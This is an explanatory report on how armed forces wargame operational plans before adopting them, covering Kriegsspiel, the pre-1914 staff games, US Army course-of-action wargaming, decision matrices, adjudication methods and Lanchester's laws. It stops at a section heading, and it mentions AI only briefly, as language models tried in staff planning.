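# Testing Military Plans by Wargaming Before Adoption, and the Use of AI in the Test

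## What it means to wargame a plan, and why it is done before adoption

A wargame is a model of conflict without real forces, in which people on opposing sides make decisions and deal with the results. Armed forces use wargames to teach officers, to explore weapons or wars that do not yet exist, and to test plans. In a test, someone plays the enemy and tries to make the plan fail before a commander commits troops to it.

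An operational plan sets out how a force will carry out a mission: which units go where and when, what supplies follow them, and who commands whom. A planning staff of officers from intelligence, operations, logistics and other branches writes the plan. The staff usually develops several courses of action (COAs), each a complete way of carrying out the mission, and the commander chooses among them. A plan for a whole campaign then goes up for approval, often as far as the defence minister or the head of government.

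Before a plan is adopted, changing it takes some hours of staff work. Afterwards, changes quickly become harder because subordinate headquarters write their own plans based on it, crews load ships in the order the landing requires, and governments make promises to allies. On 1 August 1914, with the German army about to move west, Kaiser Wilhelm II asked his chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send it east against Russia instead. Moltke refused because the deployment had taken a year to prepare and nobody could improvise another.

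Suppose a brigade (a few thousand soldiers with their vehicles) has to cross a river and take a town on the far side. The staff cannot find out in time whether the road beyond the river will carry tanks after rain, so it writes down that the road will hold and keeps working. This is a planning assumption, something planners treat as true without proof because they cannot continue without it. Any large plan rests on many of these, and the staff will have written down only some.

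To wargame the crossing, the staff puts the plan on a map and assigns a red cell to play the enemy and try to defeat the plan. (A red team is a group that challenges a plan's assumptions and reasoning, with or without a game.) The brigade's players move, the red cell responds, and someone adjudicates the result, such as how many boats sink and how long the bridge takes. Adjudication can rest on rules, calculation or an umpire's judgement. According to the wargaming handbook of NATO's transformation headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, which does not officially represent the alliance's views, every wargame needs players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences to which the players must respond.

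### Exercises, rehearsals, simulations and written analysis

People use the word "wargame" loosely for several other activities, and the river crossing helps to tell them apart.

In a field exercise, real troops would drive to a real river and bridge it while evaluators timed them. The commander would learn whether the engineers can build the bridge in the hours the plan allows, but he would be less likely to learn that the plan is wrong. According to NATO's handbook, exercise evaluators generally mark people on how well they follow their training, orders and procedures, whereas wargame players are supposed to try something different.

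A rehearsal comes after the decision to adopt a plan. On the evening before a crossing, for example, the company commanders walk over a large model of the ground, and each says what his unit does at each signal. They are there to learn the sequence and don't look for ways the plan could fail.

A computer simulation might run the crossing a thousand times with different artillery losses and report how often the brigade gets over. NATO's handbook classes an activity as simulation-assisted analysis when an automated system makes the decisions, and as a wargame only when human players make the decisions that drive the simulation. This report therefore uses a separate term, "AI-played wargame", for a game in which AI systems act as the players.

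Written analysis is the most familiar of the four. A logistics officer might work out on paper how much fuel the brigade will burn and whether the trucks can bring it over a single bridge. His fuel estimate will be more exact than any a game produces, but he has to assume how the enemy will behave. The result of one method can also be used in another. In one of the handbook's examples, a staff runs its chosen course of action through a detailed simulation to estimate the losses.

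### Why test before adoption

The most obvious reason to wargame a plan before adopting it is that an opponent reacts. In a river crossing, the red cell may hold its fire until half the brigade is across and then fire on the bridge. The brigade's staff is poorly placed to think of that because it has spent its days working out how to cross. NATO's handbook lists exposure to "adaptive, thinking adversaries" among the benefits of wargaming, along with exposure to friction and uncertainty.

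Parts of a plan can also conflict. Different officers write different annexes, and each annex can be sound even though the whole plan does not work. The fuel trucks and the reserve battalion may need the same road at the same hour, or the artillery may need to fire through airspace that the helicopters are using. Players find these conflicts when they have to carry out the plan in sequence. Whole plans can conflict too. One example aim in NATO's handbook, adapted from a recent alliance game, is to assess the coherence of two plans: whether their actions line up, what gaps lie between them, and whether one headquarters could command both at once.

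Wargaming can also expose assumptions that nobody wrote down. Markley (2015), in *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook*, a guide to the games of the US Army War College, observes that players often find the game can't go on until they make decisions nobody had anticipated. Their reasons for choosing as they do may show that someone has a real decision to make, and may help with making it. At the river, a player asks who has the authority to clear civilians off the approach road, which reveals that every timetable in the plan assumes the road is empty. The player has to notice this to move trucks down the road, while someone only reading the plan could miss it, because readers tend to pass over what a text leaves out.

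Finally, faults are easiest to fix while a plan is still on paper. A game lets a staff take risks without endangering lives or disrupting operations. NATO's handbook says that wargaming is more valuable early in a process of analysis than late, and that it makes a poor final event. A game held just before an operation may reveal a fault when it is too late to fix it. A commander who adopts a plan without seriously trying to find out whether its assumptions hold and whether an opponent could defeat it has an unvalidated plan. But according to the same handbook, wargaming alone does not validate a plan.

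People who run wargames wrote both handbooks, and they support their case more with experience and argument than with measurement. The history of such games is more mixed.

### From the Kriegsspiel to 1914

In 1812 Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian civil official, built a war game for his king on a table of terrain tiles. His son, an artillery officer, turned it into a set of rules for play on military maps and published them in 1824. The two sides gave written orders to an umpire, who moved the pieces, told each side only what its troops could see, and settled combat with dice and tables of losses. The chief of the Prussian general staff recommended the game to the army, and it became known as Kriegsspiel, "war game". Because the tables made the game slow, a group of officers in the 1870s dropped most of them and let an experienced umpire decide outcomes by judgement. NATO's handbook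 still uses the terms "rigid" and "free" Kriegsspiel for the two methods.

By the early twentieth century, general staffs were running wargames that simulated the movements of whole armies. Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* compares three strategic games from the decade before the First World War, using archival records for the British game and other historians' research for the German and Russian ones. Halstead warns that most German games of the period did not test plans. The scenario for a late 1905 staff ride (a training game for officers) put seven-eighths of the German army in the east against Russia, but the plan for a two-front war that the staff drafted later that year did not. The historian Terence Zuber reads these games as evidence of Germany's real intentions. Halstead sides with Zuber's critics, partly because the staff gave the records a lower security classification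 than it would have given a war plan.

One set of German games in 1905 did test a plan. Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, took the German side against his best officers and swept his right wing through Belgium and across the Seine west of Paris. After the first round, the senior staff officers prepared four possible French counterattacks. They played three of them, stopped to assess the results, changed the French plans and played again. This method would be acceptable today, but the games had two weaknesses. The historian Gerhard Gross argues that Schlieffen deliberately left out the French reply he considered most dangerous. The games also assumed a war against France alone, while Russia recovered from its defeat by Japan. In 1914 Moltke used the sweep through Belgium in a war on two fronts, for which Schlieffen had not intended it.

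The British held their game of the same year before they had a plan to test. Major General James Grierson, director of military operations in the new general staff, wanted to explore how an expeditionary force might reach Belgium. The scenario assumed that Germany would invade Belgium only after months of deadlock on the French frontier, and with only about seven corps, and that British troops would need at least three weeks to arrive. Over nine turns the Germans pushed the Belgians north, the British began to land, and the allies struck the German flank and took the town of Ciney. The game director ruled that the allies could not have held the town, but that their attack would have thrown German supply into chaos. William Robertson, who commanded the German team, concluded that the British would have to come quickly and in strength to have much chance of stopping such an advance.

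Halstead finds no direct causal link between the game and the new mobilisation plans of 1910. British planners did, however, come away believing that they would have time and space, and that the Germans would stay mostly south of the river Meuse. According to the historian John Gooch, these assumptions took years to eradicate. Both came from the scenario the organisers had set, not from the play, though Halstead allows that they may already have been common in the army. A later British defence ministry handbook also mistakes an assumption for a result when it credits the game with anticipating Schlieffen's plan, because the organisers had made the German march through Belgium a condition of the game.

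The Russian general staff held its game at Kiev in April 1914, after it had completed its plan. Commanders in the military districts thought the plan sent too few troops against Austria-Hungary, and the staff had already transferred one leading critic to the Caucasus. The game's declared purpose was to demonstrate the "correctness" of the deployment. In the game, a German attack brought the Russian First Army to the brink of defeat while the Second Army was too far away to help. The Russians were rescued when a British force arrived in France and Germany had to pull three corps out of East Prussia. The Russians won, and the directors took the victory as confirmation of the plan and drew few wider lessons.

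Halstead shows that the players in the Kiev game did not foresee the Russian defeat in East Prussia that August, though many writers on wargaming say that they did and that their superiors ignored them. The Russians played out a German offensive and began their own advance into East Prussia only as the game ended, so they did not test the invasion they later attempted. The near-defeat of the First Army in the game still deserved a second look. But the staff had already finished its plan and had called in the doubters to convince them, so it had little use for an unfavorable result.

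### The staff's own game and the specialists' game

Most tests of a plan today are small. In a course-of-action (COA) wargame, a planning staff plays through its own proposed course of action, move by move, before the commander chooses one. The game takes hours, or at most a few days, around a map or a screen, and the staff's own intelligence officers usually play the enemy as the red cell.

The larger kind of game is a project in its own right. The US Army War College, a school for senior officers, runs seven or eight strategic games a year, mainly for army and joint headquarters. In Markley's account, the project managers start work about 100 days before play. Each game has a sponsor, the organisation whose question it is meant to help answer, and a team with a lead analyst, facilitators, umpires and a report writer. The players may come from other government departments, think tanks and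 foreign armies, and normally nobody may attribute a remark to the person who made it. NATO's handbook advises setting three or four objectives at most for a game and having at least one or two analysts for each team of players.

CNA (2020), an American research organisation that designs games for military clients, offers a type of wargame that has no enemy. Such a game may test whether plans for foreign military cooperation in a humanitarian disaster are realistic, or examine how a change of bases would affect training. Players draw up plans in response to a scenario, the command's leaders or a panel of outside experts challenge the plans, and the players adjust them at each turn. In CNA's experience, players often learn as much from their own discussion before a move as from the response to it. CNA is describing its own service here. It also uses the term "wargame" loosely, since a flood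 does not look for weak points in a plan as an enemy would. The game can show whether the parts of a plan fit together, but not whether an enemy could defeat the plan.

Choosing between the two kinds of game mostly means weighing time against independence. A staff can run its own game early enough to change the plan, but the players wrote the plan and will have to defend it to their commander. Outsiders have less to lose, and Markley notes that an academic institution is free to take up contentious issues that other military organisations may not be. But outsiders also want three months for the work, when a headquarters in a crisis may have only three days. Most plans will probably be tested only in the staff's own game.

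## How a staff wargames a course of action, step by step

U.S. Army staffs plan in seven steps, called the military decision-making process. A headquarters receives a mission and analyses it. Its staff develops several courses of action (COAs), analyses each one, and then compares them. The commander approves one, and the staff turns it into an order. The COA wargame is part of the fourth step, COA analysis. The Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staffs from December 2020, gives detailed instructions for running it. The Army's 2022 field manual on the whole process, *Planning and Orders Production*, replaced several chapters of an older manual.

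A staff can complete step four without playing a game. According to the guide, senior officers can instead talk the plan through around a map, or the staff can run a computer simulation. Talking takes the least time, but the Army concedes that it yields little detail.

### Preparing the game

The leader of the analysis, usually the chief of staff or the executive officer, must first consider how much time is available. For a moderately trained staff, the U.S. Army allows 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each turn after that. Three hours is therefore enough for four or five turns of one course of action. If the staff divides that time among three courses of action, it can describe the starting positions and play at most one turn for each, which is barely a wargame. A brigade's turn usually covers six to eight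 hours of fighting, so four turns cover a day or slightly more. For a corps, one turn may cover two days.

The staff brings its finished COAs, a map, and the intelligence section's models of how the enemy is likely to fight. Each branch also brings its running estimate, an up-to-date account of its facts, assumptions and resources, calculated for the length of one turn. For example, if a turn lasts six hours, the logistics officer needs to know how much fuel the brigade burns in six hours.

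The Army wants the officers who developed the COAs to play them. A plans or operations officer plays the brigade's manoeuvre commander, and the senior intelligence officer plays the enemy commander. The artillery officer, the surgeon, the legal adviser and other staff represent their own fields, and liaison officers speak for the units that sent them. A red team may join if the headquarters has one. One person records the game. The chief of staff must keep it on schedule without taking a side, and the guide recommends a separate facilitator so that the leader can think about the problem.

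Before play, the leader reads out some rules. Players should not let a sense of "what the commander wants" influence the analysis, defend a COA because they wrote it, or get frustrated with the intelligence officer for playing the enemy well.

### Choosing what to play

No staff has time to wargame every hour of an operation at every place, so the Army teaches three methods for choosing which parts to play.

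With the belt method, the staff divides the area of operations into belts, strips that run across its whole width, and plays them in order. This method suits ground crossed by successive ridges or rivers, operations that fall into phases, and enemies who defend in layers. It lets the players consider together all the forces that can affect an event. A staff short of time can use only three belts, and these need not touch.

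In the avenue-in-depth method, the staff wargames one route of advance at a time from end to end, beginning with the route of the main attack. This method works well for an attack, or for a defence on ground that channels forces into separate corridors where they cannot support each other.

With the box method, the staff isolates one critical place, such as a landing zone or a river crossing, and plays it in detail. This is the quickest of the three methods, but the staff has to assume that friendly units can cope with most of what happens elsewhere. The staff also has to assume how everyone reached their starting positions, for example that the bridging trucks made it to the river.

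The Marine Corps uses the same methods and adds a fourth, in which players work through a sequence of key events, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*. With any of these methods, a staff will find only the faults that occur in the places and times it chose to play.

### Action, reaction, counteraction

The side with the initiative moves first. If the brigade is attacking, its players describe the weather and light, the support they expect from higher headquarters, and then what each unit will do during the turn, starting with the main attack. The intelligence officer then describes the enemy's reaction. In the third move, the counteraction, the brigade's players adjust what they did earlier in the turn to account for that reaction. The leader then adjudicates the result, most often with a calculator that compares the two sides' combat power, and the next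 turn begins. Marine staffs add a move for the reaction of civilians.

In battle, no commander can revise his move after seeing the other side's reply. The enemy in the game gets less help than the staff's own side. When the enemy is attacking, he makes the third move, but the U.S. Army instructs the intelligence officer to describe only adjustments already in his prepared model of the enemy, and not to improve the enemy's plan. If there is time, the intelligence officer should also brief the leader on that plan before the game "to avoid surprises".

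These rules suit the Army's purpose for the game, which is to improve the plan by coordinating actions in time, space and purpose. But they make the game a weak test of the plan, because the leader may know the enemy's script in advance and the enemy player may not depart from it. Yet the same guide tells the intelligence section to try, realistically, to win. The Marine Corps Association's *What if…?* (2002), by the staff of a Marine training programme, goes further and calls for an enemy "that thinks and acts with an independent will". How well a wargame tests the plan therefore depends largely on which of these instructions the staff follows.

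### From a turn to a decision point

In the earlier river-crossing example, suppose the brigade's engineers need 6 hours to build the bridge and an enemy tank reserve is waiting 20 km away. The intelligence officer judges that the reserve will need 3 hours to react and will then drive at 10 km/h, so it reaches the river at hour 3 + 20/10 = 5. The enemy's tanks will be on the far bank an hour before the bridge is ready for the brigade's tanks to cross.

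The engineers knew their building time and the intelligence section knew where the reserve was, but the plan's fault appears only when someone compares the time the bridge is finished with the time the reserve arrives. A staff could still miss it in a normal brigade turn of six hours, because both events fall into the same column of the record and a tired recorder may write "bridge complete" and "reserve arrives" without comparing the times. This is a good reason to put a box around the crossing and play it in one-hour turns.

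In the counteraction, a player proposes an air strike on the reserve while it is on the road. The staff judges that the strike would delay the reserve by 2 hours. The reserve would then arrive at hour 7, which leaves a margin of 1 hour.

The commander must still order the strike, and the aircraft may be needed elsewhere. The staff therefore writes into the plan a decision point, a moment or event at which the commander must choose between options the staff has already prepared. The staff finds this point by working backwards. If the aircraft need an hour from the order to the attack, the commander must give the order by hour 4 to hit the column before it reaches the river at hour 5. The column sets off at hour 3 and passes a road junction 5 km along its route half an hour later. If a drone is watching the junction, the commander then has another half an hour to decide. If the reserve stays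 where it is or takes another road, he keeps the aircraft for something else.

The staff records all this in a synchronisation matrix, a table with the turns along the top and the units down the side. The part for the crossing might look like this:

| | Action | Reaction | Counteraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Build bridge, hours 0 to 6 | | No change |
| Enemy reserve | Waits 20 km away | Leaves at hour 3, arrives at hour 5 | Arrives at hour 7 after the strike |
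| Drone | Watches far bank | | Watches road junction from hour 3 |
| Aircraft | On call | | Strike column on the road |
| Decision point | | | Strike if reserve passes junction; order by hour 4 |

A decision support template shows the same decision on a map, and a decision support matrix lists it with its options. The intelligence section receives a question (has the reserve left for the river?) and a time after which the answer is useless.

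The 1-hour margin vanishes if the bridge takes 7 hours, if the enemy reacts after 2 hours, if the column drives at 20 km/h, or if the strike delays the column by only 1 hour. The strike's effect is probably the least certain of these numbers because it rests on the staff's own ruling about an attack that has not happened. If the staff writes only "margin 1 hour" in the matrix, later readers will treat it as a fact rather than the result of four estimates. A careful staff would also prepare for the strike to fail, perhaps by sending anti-tank teams across in boats before hour 5.

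That second option is a branch, a prepared alternative within the plan. A sequel is a plan for what follows the operation. The U.S. Army advises staffs to spend one-third of their time on the basic plan and two-thirds on branches and sequels, since no battle goes as planned. Players may also change when the commander commits his reserve, who commands which units, or where the headquarters goes. They may drop a COA they find infeasible, though the Army asks them to make a proper effort to repair it first.

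The matrix needs more work before troops can use it. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an Army paper on how divisions plan large-scale combat, Harrell (2026) says one group of planners should produce a matrix divided into days. A second group then refines it into an execution matrix, usually in blocks of two or four hours, which the brigades use to fight.

### Comparing the courses of action

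Players test each course of action (COA) against the enemy's. The Army forbids them to compare their own COAs during the game and leaves that for step five of the planning process, when the staff usually scores each COA on a few criteria in a decision matrix. The commander approves the criteria around the time of the mission analysis briefing, before the staff has developed any COAs, which makes it harder to pick criteria that suit a favourite.

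Suppose the criteria are speed, risk and supply, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The staff scores two COAs on each criterion from 1 to 3, where 3 is best, so a high score for risk means a safer COA.

| Criterion | Weight | COA A | COA B | A, weighted | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Risk | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Supply | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 13 | 14 |

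COA B wins by a point. If the staff raises the weight of speed from 3 to 5, COA A wins by 19 to 18, even though neither COA has changed and the staff has learned nothing new about the enemy.

COA A is one point better on speed, two points worse on risk, and equal on supply, so its lead is the weight of speed minus twice the weight of risk. It wins whenever speed matters more than twice as much as risk, whatever the weight of supply. A commander can judge whether speed matters that much, and asking him that question is more useful than showing him the totals of 13 and 14. The result is just as sensitive to the scores as to the weights. Under the original weights, one more point for A on risk would give it 15 and the win.

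The matrix should show the commander the raw data behind the scores, the weights, and the weight at which the recommendation changes, because he can't work these out from the totals alone. The U.S. Army's guide tells staffs to remind the commander of the definitions and the raw scores, and it treats the matrix as a starting point for a conversation. But it lets planners weight the scores without saying when they must fix the weights. If they fix them after scoring, an officer who knows which course of action the commander prefers can choose weights that rank it first.

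The guide also warns that if a staff ranks COAs on fuel and on casualties and adds up the ranks, one gallon of fuel can count as much as one casualty. It suggests instead giving the worst COA on each criterion 0, the best 100, and the others a proportionate score in between. This doesn't help with only two COAs, because one always gets 0 and the other 100, whether they differ by one gallon or by ten thousand. In 2016 the Army also had to correct errors in how *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) told staffs to weight criteria.

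In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the planning process, proposes using the operation's gravest measurable risks as the criteria. Staffs would then compare, for example, a COA that suppresses enemy air defences for sixty minutes with one that does so for thirty. This would base the scores on measurable effects rather than only on the planner's opinion, though the planner would still mostly decide the weights. Brender also excludes enemy resolve and public sentiment because nobody can count them, but either can cause a plan to fail.

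He also complains that staffs are used to producing the one COA their commander has directed, "with two throwaways". He wants them to develop all three properly, since the two that lose can serve as branches or deception plans. If the alternatives were never serious, the commander learns little from the comparison, however carefully the staff scores it.

### Three games for the withdrawal from Iraq

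US Forces-Iraq, the American headquarters in Baghdad, had a milder version of this problem in late 2010. It needed an order for the last year of the campaign, and all American troops had to leave Iraq by 31 December 2011. Benson and his colleagues, planners sent from Fort Leavenworth in Kansas to help, describe what happened in *21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming* (2012). Most of the officers writing the plan were junior and had not been to staff college. They had two COAs. In the first, the three American divisions would train the Iraqi divisions in their zones. In the second, they would concentrate on selected Iraqi divisions and move some brigades to support that work. The visiting planners saw little difference between the two and told the heads of the planning branch, but everyone felt it was too late to start again.

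The visitors took over the wargames instead. For the first two they used the belt method but divided the plan by time rather than ground, with each belt covering three months of 2011. The planners spent four hours on each COA. Beforehand, to loosen the participants' attachment to either COA, the headquarters' red team led a "pre-mortem", in which they assumed that the plan had been carried out and failed, then worked out why. After hearing the results, the commanding general consulted his division commanders and chose neither COA. He ordered a hybrid that kept the training of selected Iraqi divisions but left nearly all American units where they were.

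The third game, held from 11 to 14 December 2010 in the ballroom of the Al Faw Palace, tested the hybrid. Representatives of the whole staff, the subordinate commands and the US embassy took part. In each turn, an officer walked across a huge map of Iraq and explained what his or her unit would be doing. Intelligence officers played the armed groups and the Iraqi government, and a team that studied Iraqi society played the population. The first turn covered the last six weeks of the operation, so that everybody understood how they would have to work at the end. The players then went back to January and worked forward, first by quarter, then by month, and by week for November and December.

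The game exposed practical problems, such as how to dismantle the communications network and how to keep medical evacuation and rescue forces within reach of everyone as bases closed. The staff used a spare fifth day to work on them. The game also showed that the force could not leave on time through a single port. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, then approached Turkey, Jordan and Kuwait about using more ports. Anyone who raised a problem during the game had to help solve it, a rule that discourages idle objections but possibly some useful ones too.

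The last troops left on schedule in December 2011, and Benson and his colleagues give the games much of the credit. But they were judging their own work, and readers could not compare the plan before and after the games because the order was still classified. Their best evidence is the ports, where a finding led to an identifiable action. They admit that no player foresaw the Arab Spring, which began within weeks. They also assessed only the withdrawal, not the Iraqi army left behind, parts of which collapsed at Mosul in 2014.

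Their main lesson is that the staff should play a game after the commander has chosen a COA. In the first two games the staff compared COAs, and only in the third did it work out whether and how the chosen one could be carried out. Army doctrine of 2011 allowed for such a game after the commander's choice "if time permits", which in their experience means that it never happens. They want doctrine to call for it at every headquarters above a brigade. Their case is strong, because in Baghdad the commander picked a COA that nobody had played, and commanders who combine the best parts of two options will often do the same. Without another game, the order will then contain a plan the staff has never tested.

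### Too little practice and too little time

The headquarters in Baghdad had several weeks and experienced visitors. Appleget, Kline and Burks, three retired officers who teach at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, describe what happens more often. American joint doctrine requires a staff to play each COA against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, so three COAs need six games. The large regional commands manage one at best, which pits the commander's favourite COA against the enemy's most likely one. They rarely give even that game enough time, so it becomes what wargamers call a BOGGSAT, "a bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table". Appleget, Kline and Burks rely on their experience with these commands and give no count. But their account is plausible, because at the Army's own pace for a moderately trained staff, six games of four turns each would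 take 15 to 18 hours.

Reports from the Army's tactical headquarters are similar. In *War-Gaming*, Schuler, a captain writing in an Army bulletin, calls COA analysis the least understood step of the process and says that units seldom practise it. Harrell reports that trainers in large exercises see some division staffs develop a COA and go straight on to choosing targets without analysing it. Other divisions try to develop and analyse a COA in the same meeting, which fails because the staff has no finished COA to analyse.

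Doctrine is partly to blame. Brazil's joint planning process lists what a staff should learn from a COA wargame, including risks, probable losses and decision points, but gives little guidance on how to play one, so officers have to rely on what experienced colleagues know. The American guide is much fuller, but it contains nothing concrete on how to define the conditions a staff must create before an operation can go ahead, according to the U.S. Army's *Defining Conditions for Success*. In the bridge example, such a condition might be that the reserve is at least two hours behind schedule.

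Appleget and colleagues want every officer who may serve on a general's or admiral's staff to take a basic course in designing and running wargames. Senior officers would take a separate course on what to expect from a game and how much staff time it needs. Their school already sends instructors to headquarters to teach week-long courses, in which students spend most of their time building a game on a topic their command has chosen. It had run more than 20 of these when they wrote, including five at the large regional commands. Appleget and colleagues run the programme they are recommending, and although demand for it shows that staffs feel they need the training, it doesn't show that their plans have improved.

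Training also doesn't give planners more time. Harrell proposes giving planning more people and a protected place in the schedule. He does not accept a shortage of staff as an excuse, because a division's two planning cells have 14 authorised posts between them, while some division headquarters have more than 580. Schuler suggests a standard wargame that units and schools could practise until it became familiar. Others hope to save time with large language models, AI systems that write plans and reports on request. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the Army's staff college has tried them in COA analysis.

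## How outcomes are decided in a game, and what a result can prove

In the river-crossing example, the staff judged that an air strike would delay the enemy's tanks by two hours, and the brigade got its bridge only because of that ruling. If the staff had judged the delay to be one hour, the tanks would have reached the river just as the engineers finished. Every wargame's result depends on rulings like this, so readers need to know how the umpires made them and which ones, if decided differently, would have changed the result.

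### Rigid, free and mixed adjudication

In rigid adjudication, written rules determine how far a unit moves, whether it sees the enemy and what happens when the two fight. Typically an umpire or a computer calculates the ratio of the two sides' strengths and looks up the losses in a table. Nobody can steer such a game once it has started, so Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, gives its outcome more weight than that of a game run by judgement. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department of the US Naval War College, thinks an analyst can treat a rigid game as "artificial military history" and work back from the result to its causes, provided the rules represent combat well. That is a demanding condition, because rules cover only what their designers thought of, and a table gives an exact answer even if nobody has compared it with real fighting.

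Many rigid games use dice to represent chance. In a board game that a class at the college designed and played, a small Red force scored a hit only on a 1 or 2 on a ten-sided die. Red scored five hits in a row, which happens about three times in ten thousand, and badly damaged a larger Blue fleet. A Blue player protested that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Rubel accepts dice for random events, such as a radar detection, but not as a substitute for everything the designers left out. He even defends the Japanese umpires who overturned an improbable bomb hit in the game before Midway in 1942.

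A table with fixed results avoids flukes and makes the effect of the players' decisions easier to see, but it also means that players never have to recover from bad luck. In *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a monograph from the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, US Air Force officer Hanson (2016) considers such recovery an important part of a good game.

In free adjudication, umpires decide by judgement. They can rule quickly on matters that no table covers, such as whether a surrounded garrison would give up. But two experienced umpires may rule differently, and a player who disagrees has nothing to check the ruling against. Rubel also points out that umpires in a free game often have to bring play to a point that the sponsor wants to examine, so they decide first where the game should go and then what must have happened to get it there. In one of his examples, which he admits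 is a bit contrived, umpires sink several ships only because the sponsor wants to see how a headquarters handles reports of losses. Those sinkings are not evidence that the ships are vulnerable. Rubel concludes that free games are good for finding defects in plans but cannot show "who would win".

In mixed adjudication, the umpire starts from a calculated result and changes it where it makes no sense. A COA wargame works this way when the leader consults a combat-power calculator and then gives a ruling. The umpire can catch an absurd result and account for things the calculation leaves out, such as a traffic jam. The risk is that he may step in selectively, since people tend to question a result they dislike more readily than one they like. Unless the recorder writes down both the calculated result and the change, nobody can tell afterwards which decided the game. Hanson allows umpires to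 overrule a result, but only after impartial analysis and with the reasons on record.

### Lanchester's square law

A calculated result depends on its inputs, so calculation is not necessarily the safe choice. In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published what is now the best-known formula for combat. It describes a fight in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit and switches to a new target after destroying the last one. Each side's rate of loss depends on how many enemy units are still firing and how effective each one is.

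Call the numbers on the two sides A and B, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units. Then:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

As the fight goes on, aA² and bB² shrink at the same rate, 2abAB, so the difference between them, aA² − bB², stays constant. This is the square law, which defines a side's fighting strength as the effectiveness of one unit times the square of the number of units.

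Suppose 100 units fight 80 of equal quality until one side has none left. The larger side ends with √(100² − 80²) = 60 units, so it loses 40 while destroying all 80 enemies. Its advantage grows during the fight. If each unit has a one-in-ten chance of destroying an enemy in the first few minutes, the larger side loses 8 units on average and the smaller side loses 10. That leaves 92 against 70, which raises the ratio from 1.25 to 1.31.

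Better training or gunsights, for example, can make each unit on the smaller side more effective than each unit on the larger one. The smaller side wins once its units are more than (100/80)², or about 1.56, times as effective.

| Effectiveness per unit, smaller side relative to larger | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Larger side | 60 |
| 1.4 | Larger side | 32 |
| 1.5 | Larger side | 20 |
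| 1.6 | Smaller side | 12 |
| 2.0 | Smaller side | 37 |

Raising the estimate of how well the crews shoot from 1.5 to 1.6 changes the reported result from a victory for the larger side to a defeat. Intelligence officers can count tanks in a photograph, but they have to estimate the crews' shooting, and few could justify choosing one of those values over the other. If nobody checks the estimate, the person who enters it determines the result of the game.

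The choice of formula can also change the winner. When gunners fire into an area without seeing individual targets, their hits also depend on how many targets are in it, and Lanchester's linear law applies instead of his square law. Under the linear law, 100 units fighting 80 of equal quality win with only 20 left, and the smaller side wins if its units are more than 1.25 times as effective. If they are 1.4 times as effective, the larger side wins with 32 units left under the square law, but the smaller side wins with about 9 left under the linear law.

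A staff that reports a calculated result should also report the value of an input, such as relative crew quality, at which the winner changes. A commander can't judge whether "60 survivors" is right, but he may have a view on whether the enemy's crews could be one and a half times as good as his own.

### Why one play is weak evidence

Most wargames are played only once. Suppose a plan has a fault that appears in 30% of plays, perhaps because it depends on where the red cell puts its reserve. A single game has a 70% chance of missing it, and the chance that five independent games all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. To be 95% sure of seeing the fault at least once, the staff would need nine games. For a fault that appears in 5% of plays, they would need 59 games.

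This arithmetic holds only if the games are independent, and a staff's games seldom are, because they usually share a scenario, a set of rules and many of the players. If every game assumes that the road beyond the river will carry tanks, no number of games will show that it won't. Suppose instead there is an even chance that something in the shared scenario hides the fault completely. Five games would then fail to reveal it 58% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.17), and a thousand games would still fail half the time. After a few plays, the staff would learn more by changing an assumption than by repeating the same game.

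Rubel describes a large military organisation that mistakenly tried to combine the findings of many wargames by giving more weight to whatever came up most often. The findings were mainly comments from senior experts, and the same experts tended to attend game after game. An expert with a favourite theory would make the same remark each time, and the system would count it as several findings. Rubel prefers to collect different faults from different games without counting how often each one appears. If one game reveals a muddled chain of command for air support and another reveals a shortage of a certain weapon, both are worth knowing.

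A discussion of game design on the site of CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, suggests that playing several games under the same rules might show how various factors relate to one another. Repeated games are hard to organize, however, especially the large, detailed ones that armed services tend to run.

### What repeated simulation adds

A computer can repeat a calculation as often as the staff likes. In the river crossing, the staff expected the bridge at hour 6 and the delayed reserve at hour 7. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be right, an hour too early or an hour too late. The bridge is then ready before the reserve arrives in six of the nine possible combinations, so a plan with "a margin of 1 hour" fails one time in three. A real simulation would vary dozens of quantities over thousands of runs, but the staff would likewise learn how often the plan works and which estimates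 matter most.

If the air strike achieves nothing, however, the reserve arrives at hour 4, 5 or 6, and the bridge is ready first in only one of the nine combinations. Repeating the game with the two-hour delay built in would never show this, so the staff has to think of changing the delay.

Hanson describes the same limit. With known forces and known hit rates, repeated runs can give a likely range for the number of ships a missile salvo would damage, or for the munitions a campaign would use. But an adaptive opponent may do something outside the model. Hanson and Rubel both draw on the work of John Hanley, who ranked problems by what the analyst doesn't know. Analysts can calculate the effects of chance. An opponent's free choices are harder to analyze, and situations that analysts understand too poorly to define are the hardest. Much of war is of this last kind, so a staff needs human players.

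Norway's defence research establishment, FFI, has tried to combine the two. FFI's *Krigsspill i operasjonsplanlegging* (wargaming in operational planning) describes SWAP, a demonstration system that supports a staff while it wargames a plan. The simulation keeps track of the many factors of time and space in a course of action, and it can help the umpire with combat results. FFI tried it in a wargame with 52 cadets from the Norwegian Military Academy and is also using it to find out what users need. Keeping track of time and space may be the more valuable function, because a program that tracks the timing of both the bridge and the enemy's reserve can flag a clash that a tired recorder would miss. A related FFI report argues that computer assistance could help commanders visualise, evaluate and share different possibilities. SWAP is a proof of concept, so it provides evidence that staffs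 can wargame this way, but not yet that doing so improves their plans.

### Finding a fault and certifying a plan

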